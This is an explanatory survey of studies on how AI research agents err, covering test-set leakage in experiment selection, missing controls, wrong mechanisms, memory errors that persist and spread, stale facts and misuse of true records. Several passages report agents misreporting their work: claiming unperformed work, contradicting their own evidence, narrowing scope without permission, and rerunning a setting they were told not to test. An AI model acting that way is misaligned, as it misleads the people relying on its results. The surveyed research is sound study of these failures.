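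The systems made other arbitrary choices without explaining them, so a reader would take them for considered decisions. Given a list of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory chose the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across levels of difficulty, but when the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset, the share of easy datasets among its choices rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. When the instructions offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one came first, and The AI Scientist v2 often used a different measure. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked measures to flatter its results.

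### Choosing experiments by their test scores

If an agent runs several experiments and uses the test scores to decide which to report, the headline result can be too high even when every number in the paper is accurate. Suppose five methods would each be right 80% of the time on unlimited data. On a test of 1,000 items, each score varies by about 1.3 percentage points through chance. If those variations are independent, the highest of the five scores averages about 81.5%, and the highest of 20 averages about 82.4%. Researchers avoid this by choosing a method on separate validation data and using the test set only once, at the end.

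Luo and colleagues tested whether the two systems kept to this rule. For each of 20 projects, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then made a second version with the test scores in reverse order and the other scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments in both versions.

| Experiment the system selected | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
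|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation data | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. Test scores strongly influenced both systems, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst experiment in almost half of the reversed trials. The systems' design causes this by letting the component that ranks experiments see the test results. Someone reading only the finished paper would see one experiment with a good score and might never learn about the others.

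Luo and colleagues tested specific systems that used older models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, which wrote the code in The AI Scientist v2. A newer model might choose more carefully. Hiding the test scores from the ranking component would prevent it from using them in its rankings, whichever model the system used.

### Experiments without the right control

Code can follow the agent's plan exactly and still fail to answer the question. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from 30 published papers on the behaviour of language models and asked them to rediscover the findings without seeing the original experimental designs or conclusions.

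One paper tested whether a patient's race affects a language model's medical predictions. It removed every indication of race from the clinical notes, added back a single racial label, and compared predictions for notes that were otherwise identical. The four agents in the benchmark skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's background, so their experiments could not isolate the effect of the label. Two agents scored zero on this task, and none scored above 34.2 out of 100.

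Across the benchmark, most errors came from planning and drawing conclusions, with fewer from writing or running code. When Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' incorrect claims, only 4.5% to 10.9% were plausible alternatives to the original paper's findings. The marking could penalise such claims even when they were valid discoveries, which might explain part of the pattern. They ran most of the experiments in August 2025 with GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

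### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can also reach a correct result and explain it incorrectly. Eulig (2026) calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" in *Position*. The agents in the paper used a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. Fast charged particles give off flashes of light as they move through the ice, and the agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times could distinguish electrons from muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron.

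One measure that works is the share of the light that arrives almost at once:

*f*(*W*) = photons arriving within time *W* of the first ÷ all photons detected

With *W* set to one nanosecond, the share at a distance of 10 metres averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. It is higher for muons because a muon travels in a straight line, and a short stretch of its path sends a sharp burst of light towards the detector.

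None of the five agents given only the open question chose this measure. Three instead calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, a real difference that could separate the two particles. The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst, but the opposite is true. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons as muon events, and a few late photons stretched each event's duration, so its first quarter took in more of the light. At 25 metres, where the numbers of photons were similar, both averages were 0.51.

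The explanation matters because it determines where people expect the result to hold. Someone who believed the agents' explanation would expect the method to work wherever electrons produce a sharp burst, and would have no reason to suspect that it depends on the number of photons.

Eulig found the pattern in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8 for the Gemini models. The full paper describes another Gemini run with an unsupported explanation but excludes it because the answer was also wrong. The agent in that run claimed to separate the particles almost completely at 10 metres, but a recalculation from its own data showed a result close to chance.

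An agent could be honest about one piece of evidence and still make this error. In one set of runs, Eulig's instructions included the false statement that electrons have the higher early share. All five Claude agents rejected it after looking at the data. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and justified it by claiming that a muon's light is naturally spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

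The agents did better with more guidance. When Eulig supplied the correct formula and the physics behind it, all five Claude agents used it properly and noted that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where each event had only about four photons. This uncertainty was statistical, so more simulated events could reduce it. With a five-step procedure that told agents to challenge their own conclusions, none of the five Claude runs showed the pattern, but both Gemini runs did.

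Eulig accepts that a correct output can be enough when people will use a method only under the conditions they tested. Scientific claims usually extend beyond those conditions. The sample is small and covers one simulation, and only one person classified the runs, so the results show that the problem exists in two model families but not how common it is.

### Newer models and longer runs

Most of these studies tested models that are at least a year old, and models have improved since. Two studies from October 2026 include much newer models but test them on different tasks, so their results can't show how far the older error rates have fallen.

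*FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, on software that they had to extend in stages. When one stage contained an error, the agents failed to notice it in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection failed far more often than repair. Even when the agents' own tests addressed every requirement, 45% of the stages failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

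*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real research. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 papers, mostly their own, and listed what a good follow-up would have to contain. Nine agents then attempted each study, with no time limit and up to five rounds of further work if they stopped early. They could use the original code, the data and the internet.

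None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code or the required procedure, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. These categories overlap and mix silent errors with invented results. Only two submissions presented results typed directly into the code as if a program had computed them.

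Some newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of the 15 studies, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. A submission failed if it missed a single integrity item, so GPT-6 Astra failed on four studies despite meeting 97.8% of the individual items. GPT-6 Astra also marked the submissions, so the marking may have favoured its own work.

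Longer runs were not reliably better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours and met 52% of the scientific requirements, while GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 2.9 hours and met 75%. Lee and colleagues measured the relationship with Somers' D, which runs from −1, when longer runs always do worse, to 1, when they always do better. Across agents working on the same study, it was −0.32, largely because the slower agents were also weaker. Across studies by the same agent, it was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. Harder studies may take longer and score lower, so this second comparison doesn't show what an agent would achieve on the same study with more time.

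The researchers read the records of 64 runs to find out why the agents fell short. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of going back to fix the problem. In 21, it reduced the scope of the study without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or making an easier comparison. An agent that openly reports a missed target has not made a silent error, although its study remains unfinished.

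In one of Claude Fable 5's runs, a check hid an error. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished, using the launcher's list of experiments. The second program reported 41 of 41 complete because the four missing experiments were not on that list. The agent continued to rely on this checking program in later reviews.

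## How a saved error spreads through later work

Claude Fable 5 had saved its faulty checking program, so its later reviews could not reveal the four missing experiments either. If it had instead counted the experiments in its reasoning, the next review might have recounted them and noticed the omission.

An error saved to memory remains until someone removes it, whereas an error in the context window usually disappears when the run ends or the harness compacts the prompt. The agent later rereads the saved error as an established result, usually without the doubts it had when saving it.

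### How a doubt disappears

An agent with persistent memory saves a result, summarises it, retrieves it for a later task, acts on it, and saves the outcome, which restarts the cycle. The agent can lose a caveat at any step.

Suppose that in the invented kidney study, the agent notices that some patients have no second blood test. It writes in its reasoning that some of them may have died, and that it should check this before judging whether the drug is safe. It then drops them as incomplete and saves the cleaned table with the note "Data cleaned, units harmonised, use this file for all analyses". The note doesn't mention the possible deaths, and nobody can tell from the table that any patients are missing. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found similar errors in the saved memories of AI personal assistants. The assistants recorded suggestions as confirmed information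 even though the user had never accepted them, and sometimes left out the conditions attached to a suggestion.

The harness then compacts the prompt, which removes the agent's reasoning about the missing patients. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a hedged finding can become an unhedged one when an agent merges and shortens its records. Long projects can't avoid this shortening. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes months-long runs in which the research log grew to hundreds of entries, more than the agent could use, so the researchers had it write a compact synthesis instead. Compaction can also make an agent forget what it has already dealt with. In three of the five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent treated an old message as new and gave itself up to 260 seconds of extra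 time.

On the second day of the kidney study, the agent searches for patient data and retrieves the table and the note, neither of which mentions the missing patients. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary written months ago can override newer evidence because the search ranks the summary higher.

Using the table, the agent then finds few cases of severe kidney failure among patients who took the drug and saves a new note: "Severe kidney failure is rare in both groups." On the third day, it uses this note to justify leaving severe failure out of the main analysis. Its memory now holds two records that agree, but the agent derived the second from the first.

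*Is this machine playing?* (2026) tested whether a false note can cause later failures. Its agents spent 30 hours practising tasks such as building tall towers, and kept notes in text files. One agent had recorded that it must throw towers into place, although it could place them without throwing. The researchers removed this belief from the notes of an otherwise identical copy, which built significantly taller towers than the original. The agents had recorded different false beliefs, and some had recorded none, so comparing their notes might expose such errors.

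### Why a correction may not replace the error

Agents often correct their notes by adding text to the end. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examined an agent's notes from puzzle games whose rules it had to work out. In one game, the agent first described the player's piece as covering two cells. It later added a "correction" to one cell, then restored the two-cell description eighty actions after that. The original was right, but the agent left both versions in the file, 65 lines apart, and marked neither as withdrawn. It could settle contradictions like this by checking a separate log of the game. A research agent can do the same only if it has kept the original data and outputs.

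Correcting an error in the notes also leaves the code unchanged. In *The Machine in the Lab*, Meiklejohn describes using an agent to research a tool that identifies songs during concerts by the band Goose. Meiklejohn explains in *The Safeguards Have to Run* that the agent's first research notebook treated the first and last 90 seconds of a recording as composed music and the rest as improvisation. The second notebook explicitly rejected a 90-second rule, but its first program still used it. Meiklejohn eventually discarded both notebooks.

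*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured how often facts stayed right or wrong as agents passed notes along a chain. Each agent tried to learn the rules of a game world and left a note for its successor. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was also right in the next 89% of the time. A wrong fact was still wrong in the next note 60% of the time and corrected 16% of the time. With GPT-6 Astra, wrong facts were still wrong 49% of the time and corrected 20% of the time.

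False statements were rare, at 6% or less of the facts in later notes. Missing facts were a bigger problem, because an agent added a missing fact to the next note only about 15% of the time. The successors could also test what they read by playing the game. In the kidney study, an agent reading the note about the cleaned table gets no such feedback unless it repeats the cleaning.

### What happens when agents learn from their own work

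Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how the choice of what to save affects an agent over thousands of tasks. Each memory record paired a past task with the agent's response. For each new task, the agent retrieved the records of the most similar past tasks and used them as examples.

They ran three agents, mostly with the model GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, with four past examples for each.
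- AgentDriver predicted a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 cases, with one example for each. A prediction succeeded if its average distance from the true path was below a set limit.
- CIC-IoT Agent identified attacks on internet-connected devices in 1,200 cases, with three examples for each.

All three started with a small memory of 100 or 180 records. The researchers compared four rules for adding to it. A fixed memory never grew, and an "add all" memory kept every response. A coarse check used a language model to judge whether a response was good enough to keep. A strict check compared the response with the known correct answer, to simulate a careful human reviewer.

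| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent: accuracy (final records) | AgentDriver: success (final records) | CIC-IoT Agent: accuracy (final records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add all | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Coarse check | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict check | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

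Saving everything made two of the agents perform worse than saving nothing new, and made almost no difference to the third. The strict check gave the best results for all three. The coarse check nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, but AgentDriver still performed worse with it than with a fixed memory, which contained only correct paths from the original dataset.

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following, the tendency of an agent's output to resemble a stored output when the new task closely resembles the retrieved one. For EHRAgent, they measured the similarity between outputs with software that detects copied code. As a memory grows, the agent finds closer matches and follows their stored outputs more closely, whether or not those outputs are right. The pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. This evidence is a correlation between running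 averages, so it can't by itself show how much an agent copied from any one record.

Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of errors in a further experiment with AgentDriver. They let the agent retrieve the same past cases but replaced its stored predictions with the true paths. Performance improved immediately. With the add-all and coarse rules, the gap between the normal agent and this error-free version widened with more tasks. Errors in retrieved examples led to new errors, which the agent saved and later retrieved, a process the researchers call error propagation. With the strict check, the normal agent started behind the error-free version but slowly caught up, and slightly overtook it after about 2,000 tasks.

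Errors present from the start also hurt performance. When the researchers added random noise to the paths in AgentDriver's initial memory, its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added no new records.

### Deleting records that don't help

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records. A usage rule deleted records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved over the last few hundred tasks. A history rule deleted records that the agent had used several times with poor results on average. A combined rule applied both.

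| Check used | Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict | Usage | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Strict | History | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Strict | Combined | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Coarse | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Coarse | Usage | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Coarse | History | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
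| Coarse | Combined | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

The history rule improved all three agents when used with the strict check. The combined rule cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 248 while raising its accuracy by four points. The history rule reduced CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy by more than seven points when used with the coarse check, because an unreliable quality check can delete good records as well as save bad ones.

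The history rule helped partly because some records made poor examples even when the tasks looked alike. The 2025 paper calls this misaligned experience replay. In the version published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe these records as work that seems correct but is of little use, or even misleading, as an example. Such records are hard to detect when they are saved, but the results of later tasks can reveal them. The 2026 version therefore uses those results as ready-made labels for the quality of each record.

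These experiments used short tasks with known answers and a model that is now old. The strict check needed the correct answer, which a scientist investigating an open question doesn't have. A newer model might copy its examples less readily. That would not protect the kidney study, where the agent loads a faulty table as data, because even a correct program would compute the wrong result from it.

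### Errors of writing, storage and retrieval

A wrong answer from memory can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example from the kidney study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The record omits or distorts something important | The note leaves out the doubt about missing patients |
| Storage | New information fails to replace the old, or wrongly overwrites it | The agent saves a repaired table, but the note still names the old one |
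| Retrieval | The agent misses the right record or finds the wrong one | A search for "creatinine" misses a warning filed under "blood tests" |
| Staleness | The record was right when the agent saved it but no longer is | A hospital sends corrected laboratory results on the second day |

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents tests designed to tell the first three apart. For each failure, a language model checked whether the fact was in memory, whether its important details had survived, whether the system had retrieved it, and whether the answering model had used it properly. On 100 examples that people also graded, the model identified the type of error correctly 98.4% of the time.

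One test hid a condition in a short description of an invented man called Thorne, who starts building clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. One memory system recorded that he builds them and that he keeps a chart of his motivation, but left out the minimum of 8. The model that used this memory was asked whether Thorne would start a figure at 5 out of 10, and it replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full new build but might do a smaller task. The correct answer was no. The model never received the minimum, so it could not have recovered it by reasoning better.

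A harder version spread each rule over three separate sentences, and all four memory systems that Garg and colleagues tested lost or altered important details. The doubt in the kidney study is also spread over three places. The agent's reasoning mentions the possible deaths, the cleaning program contains the rule that drops patients, and the program's output shows how many remain. A summary of any one would leave out the connection between them.

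Using a more capable model inside the memory system mostly did not help, and sometimes made the results worse because the model wrote longer records that cluttered later searches. Keeping every conversation word for word removed the writing errors but made retrieval harder when the answer depended on several scattered facts. A research agent that saves its whole transcript therefore still needs a way to find the relevant warning. The tests used invented facts about people, and the main comparison ran the memory system on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the error rates may not carry over to scientific notes.

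Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, traced actual failures in four memory systems backwards by recording which operation produced each piece of information and which later operations used it. For 160 failures, human annotators then looked for the earliest decisive fault, meaning the first faulty step whose correction would have led to the right answer if every later step had worked properly.

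Where the fault occurred depended on the system's design. Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations and updates them, often failed while writing or updating. It also sometimes changed a record's date during an update without changing its content, which could make an old fact look new. Systems that mainly store and search text failed more often at retrieval or in the final answer. Even with the full record of operations, the best automatic method found the faulty step in only 46% of cases.

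An agent can retrieve the right record and still give a wrong answer. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, found that a model sometimes invented an answer even when the correct one was in its context window. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that as memory systems improved, more of their failures involved information that the agent had retrieved but not used. The most common failure was still not retrieving the information at all.

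### Facts that have expired

A record can go out of date without anyone contradicting it. Suppose the agent has noted that one hospital's creatinine results are comparable throughout the year. The hospital later writes that its laboratory changed its testing equipment in March. The message doesn't refer to the note, but the agent should now check whether the results from before and after March are comparable.

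Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 everyday cases of this kind for *STALE* and call them implicit conflicts. In the simpler cases, both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user who once lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the harder cases, a change in one fact invalidates another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers placed each pair of statements in a history of unrelated conversations up to 150,000 tokens long.

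They then asked three types of question about each case. The first was simply whether the old fact still held. The second was worded as if it did, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third, such as a request for a commuting plan, mentioned neither statement, but a sensible answer depended on the user's current situation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. In the simpler cases, it recognised the outdated fact 92% of the time when asked directly, but resisted the false assumption only 30% of the time. In the harder cases, these figures fell to 69% and 14%. A model may therefore identify a fact as outdated when asked and still follow an instruction that assumes it. "Use this file for all analyses", from the kidney study, is such an instruction.

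LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that asked about the old fact or assumed it. But when writing to memory, it marked only 3.3% of the relevant old entries it had found as needing an update. The old and new facts both stayed in memory, and the answering model often relied on the old one.

Their own prototype, CUPMem, reviews old records whenever new evidence arrives. It can keep a record, replace it, mark it as stale, or mark the current state as unknown. It also looks for records that the new evidence might affect indirectly. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It was much weaker at acting on a change that the question didn't mention. There it scored 32% in the simpler cases and 43% in the harder ones, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

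Research agents face another version of this problem because they calculate many saved figures from other saved figures. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) includes tests of whether a system recalculates a stored value after its inputs change. If the kidney agent restores the missing patients to its table, every average it saved earlier is out of date. Corrections may also fail to last. *StreamMemBench* (2026) identified cases in which an agent accepted a correction immediately but repeated the mistake in the next task.

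Some systems simply give older records less influence. *AutoResearchClaw* keeps lessons from past runs and weights each one by

*w* = *s* × 2^(−*t*/30)

where *s* is the lesson's severity score and *t* its age in days. By default, a lesson therefore loses half its weight every 30 days. After three days it still has 93% of its original weight, so the rule would do little to limit an error in a study as short as the kidney example. It also weakens true lessons as fast as false ones.

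### The chance of an error among 50 saved results

Small error rates add up over a long project. Suppose an agent saves 50 results, each with a 2% chance of being silently wrong, and that the errors are independent. The chance that at least one result is wrong is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If a check catches 80% of errors before the agent saves them, and the agent corrects those it catches, the chance for each result falls to 0.4%. The chance of at least one error becomes

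1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

To bring it below 5%, the check would have to catch about 95% of errors.

The 2% rate is an assumption, and real rates may be much higher. Scientists checked statements from Kosmos and found about a fifth of them inaccurate. At that rate, a report with ten statements would have an 89% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent.

Errors in research are rarely independent, because later results use earlier ones. The table compares three simplified ways the 50 results could be related.

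| How the results are related | Chance that at least one is wrong | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each is separate, with a 2% chance of error | 64% | 1 |
| Each builds on the one before, inherits any error in it, and adds a 2% chance of a new one | 64% | 19 |
| All use one file with a 2% chance of error, and add no errors of their own | 2% | 1, because either all 50 are wrong or none are |

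The 64% figure is therefore a poor guide to how far an error spreads. In the chain, an early mistake affects almost everything after it. With the shared file, a project is much less likely to contain an error, but a single error spoils every result. The overnight training run described in the O'Reilly article was close to the shared-file case, because the linter changed a setting in a file that every later experiment used.

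Most projects have both shared and separate risks of error. Suppose 50 results depend on one shared file that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each result also has about a 1% chance of its own error. Each result then has about a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one result is wrong is about 40%, including a 1% chance that all 50 are wrong because the file is wrong.

Checks are not independent either. The 80% figure is an average over many errors, but a check that relies on the same faulty table or mistaken assumption as the original work may miss every error of one kind. In the kidney study, someone could check the arithmetic in all thirty analyses without discovering that the table lacked patients who had died. One careful check of the table would protect all thirty, so checks are most valuable for the results that the most later work depends on.

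Many errors don't affect the conclusion. A mislabelled chart may be harmless. A mistake in the units of creatinine can cancel out, since the percentage change between two tests on the same patient is the same in milligrams or micromoles. If only a quarter of errors matter, the chance that at least one of the 50 results contains an error that matters is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. If the main conclusion rests on just five independent results, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 10%.

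### When memory prevents mistakes

Agents without memory have to relearn the same lessons. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of memory in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sequences of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one condition the agents kept their conversation and files from earlier problems, and in the other they started afresh on each problem.

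Memory helped all five agents find good solutions sooner but did not reliably improve their final answers. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with memory led those without it by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with memory. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs, so small differences at the deadline may be due to chance.

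Saved failures can be especially useful. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of coding patterns known to fail. The agent eventually recovered from 96.8% of its streaks of bugs with the list and 86.2% without it. It fixed the problem at the first attempt 72.4% of the time with the list and 41.4% without it. A crash is clear evidence of failure, so entries on this list are probably more reliable than an agent's conclusions about a scientific question.

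An agent must also follow what it has recorded. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), one system tested training for 100 epochs, or full passes through the data, at least six times across several runs, and every test failed. The agent ran these tests despite instructions that the setting didn't work and should not be tested again, arguing that the circumstances were different this time.

However, if an agent wrongly saves a good idea as a failure, later work that relies on that record can miss the idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never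 fundamentally changed course, despite repeated negative reviews from AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgement and poor backtracking, and they did not test whether saved notes contributed. A file listing the rejected hypotheses as failures would make agents even less likely to reconsider them.

Rereading old work can also reveal an error. In an example from *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), an agent spent fifteen actions on a text-classification program without getting it to run. The harness then cleared the agent's context window, so the agent had to reread its saved draft. It noticed a mistake in how the program set aside data for testing, fixed it, and completed its first successful run five actions after the reset.

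## When a saved record should not decide the next step

Rereading old work helps when it contains a mistake, but even an accurate record can lead an agent to a wrong decision. Suppose the agent in the invented kidney study saves the note "Patients on the drug had more hospital admissions, p = 0.03". The arithmetic is right, and the note names the program that produced the figure. But the agent may have compared nineteen other outcomes before it found this one, and the note leaves that out.

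*The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (Pan and Chen, 2026) separates three questions about such a record. Factuality is whether the record is correct, provenance is where it came from and how it was produced, and use validity is whether it can properly support the current decision, given everything else in the history. The note about admissions is correct and traceable, but it may still be invalid as confirmation that the drug does harm.

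Ding and colleagues divide everything an agent stores, including permissions and instructions, in a similar way. They ask what authority a stored item has to influence an action, which users, tasks and times it covers, and whether it is evidence, a preference, a rule or a commitment to act. An agent misuses evidence by drawing too strong a conclusion from it, and misuses a saved permission by doing something that nobody allowed.

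### One p-value in two notebooks

Pan and Chen's main example is two notebooks, each with an accurately recorded p-value of 0.03. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. In one notebook, the researcher chose the outcome and sample size in advance and followed the plan. In the other, the researcher looked through twenty outcomes and ended the search once one of them counted as significant, which usually means a p-value below 0.05.

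If the drug has no effect, one planned test has a 5% chance of a false positive at the 0.05 threshold, while twenty independent tests have about a 64% chance of producing at least one. The chance that at least one of the twenty gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, compared with 3% for the planned test.

The two notebooks also differ in how strong their evidence is. Suppose a test gives a significant result 80% of the time when an effect is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. A significant result in the planned test is then 16 times as likely if the effect is real. With twenty outcomes, one of which the drug affects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 92%. If the drug affects none of them, the chance is 64%. At least one significant result is therefore weak evidence that the drug works, because it is only 1.4 times as likely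 when the drug affects one outcome as when it affects none.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests the threshold becomes 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%, and a p-value of 0.03 no longer counts as significant. The agent can apply the correction only if it knows how many tests were run. That number has to come from other records: the plan, the list of outcomes and the order in which the agent looked at them. A better memory search wouldn't help, because a search for the drug's effects would already return the right note. After checking the other records, the agent could still use the result as a lead to test on new patients.

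### Five ways to misuse a true record

SciValidityBench, an October 2026 benchmark by Pan and Chen, tests whether models notice such conditions. It has 64 task types in six fields, including clinical research, machine learning and bioinformatics. Each task type involves one of five ways to misuse a true record.

| Misuse | Task types | Example from the kidney study |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting a selected result as a planned test | 24 | The agent reports the one significant outcome out of twenty as confirmed |
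| Treating an analysis as blind after seeing the outcome | 8 | The agent looks at the rates of kidney failure, then fixes its analysis plan |
| Combining measurements that share only a name | 12 | Two hospitals record "kidney failure", but one counts only patients on dialysis |
| Treating every blank alike | 12 | A missing blood test may mean that nobody ordered it, that the sample failed or that the patient had died |
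| Letting past effort decide | 8 | The agent keeps a statistical model because it spent a day on it, although another would now serve better |

The benchmark defines use validity formally. Let *E* be all the events in the history that the agent can see, such as plans, runs, observations and earlier decisions. A fixed procedure *C* works out from them the conditions that govern the decision:

*G* = *C*(*E*)

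A rule *O* then gives the one action those conditions permit. If the agent chooses action *a*, its score is

*U* = 1 if *a* = *O*(*G*), and 0 otherwise

The agent's choice is valid only if it matches the one the full history justifies. The agent picks from a short list of actions, such as calling a result confirmed or exploratory, so a program can mark the answer without another model's judgement. This scoring requires every history to have exactly one right answer, so the benchmark leaves out questions on which scientists often disagree, such as whether two measurements are similar enough to combine.

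### Histories that differ in one fact

Pan and Chen test whether a model uses the deciding condition by giving it two histories that differ in a single fact. In one pair, the researcher locks the analysis plan at step 4 in both histories. The researcher opens the outcome data at step 6 in one history, which permits a confirmatory analysis, and at step 2 in the other, which makes the analysis exploratory. The request and the available answers are the same in both.

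The main test used 640 very short histories of three events each, so a crowded context window is unlikely to be the cause of a wrong answer.

Pan and Chen gave models the same histories in several forms: the full list of events, the results of a keyword search, and the events linked by their order and the objects they mention. Another form explicitly stated the governing conditions, for example, that the researcher had seen the outcome before locking the plan.

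| Model | Full history | Keyword search | Linked events | Conditions stated | Gain over linked events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8% | 80.2% | 79.4% | 98.1% | 18.8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 90.2% | 18.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 55.6% | 58.6% | 56.6% | 67.8% | 11.3 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 48.0% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 57.0% | 9.2 points |

The percentages are shares of valid choices. The models already had the necessary facts in the full history, but stating what those facts implied raised every score. The effect was largest in the tasks about seeing an outcome too early, where Qwen3-14B made valid choices about half the time with the other versions and every time with the conditions stated.

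These four models are small and old. Pan and Chen repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found gains of 47.0 to 48.6 points. Since no score can exceed 100%, neither model, when given the linked events, can have chosen validly in more than about 53% of cases. It is odd for much stronger models to score so far below Qwen3-14B's 79.4%, so something other than the model may have differed between the two evaluations.

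The gain can also be explained by Pan and Chen's knowledge of the tasks rather than by better scientific judgement. They wrote the procedure that works out the conditions, and they knew which conditions each task depended on. In 22 of the 64 task types, a stated condition matched one of the available answers word for word. Without those tasks, the gains shrank to between 8.3 and 14.8 points. Another control compared a list of the conditions with the plain facts, padded to the same length. Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B scored about 19 points higher with the list, Gemma-3-12B scored almost the same with either, and Phi-3.5-mini scored 29.5 points lower with the list. Phi-3.5-mini did much better when the same conditions came in a structured ledger.

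Giving a model more of its history can also mislead it. In the tasks about past effort, the model should ignore the effort the researcher has already made. Qwen3-14B made a valid choice in all of these tasks with the linked events, but in only 85% of them when the conditions were explicit.

### The repair test

A model that always answers "exploratory" is right about every history in which the researcher looked too early, so Pan and Chen checked whether the model's answers to each pair of histories changed or stayed the same when they should. When the conditions were given in a plain list, Qwen3-14B responded correctly to every pair and Gemma-3-12B to 91% of them, but Mistral-7B did so for only 56% and Phi-3.5-mini for 44%.

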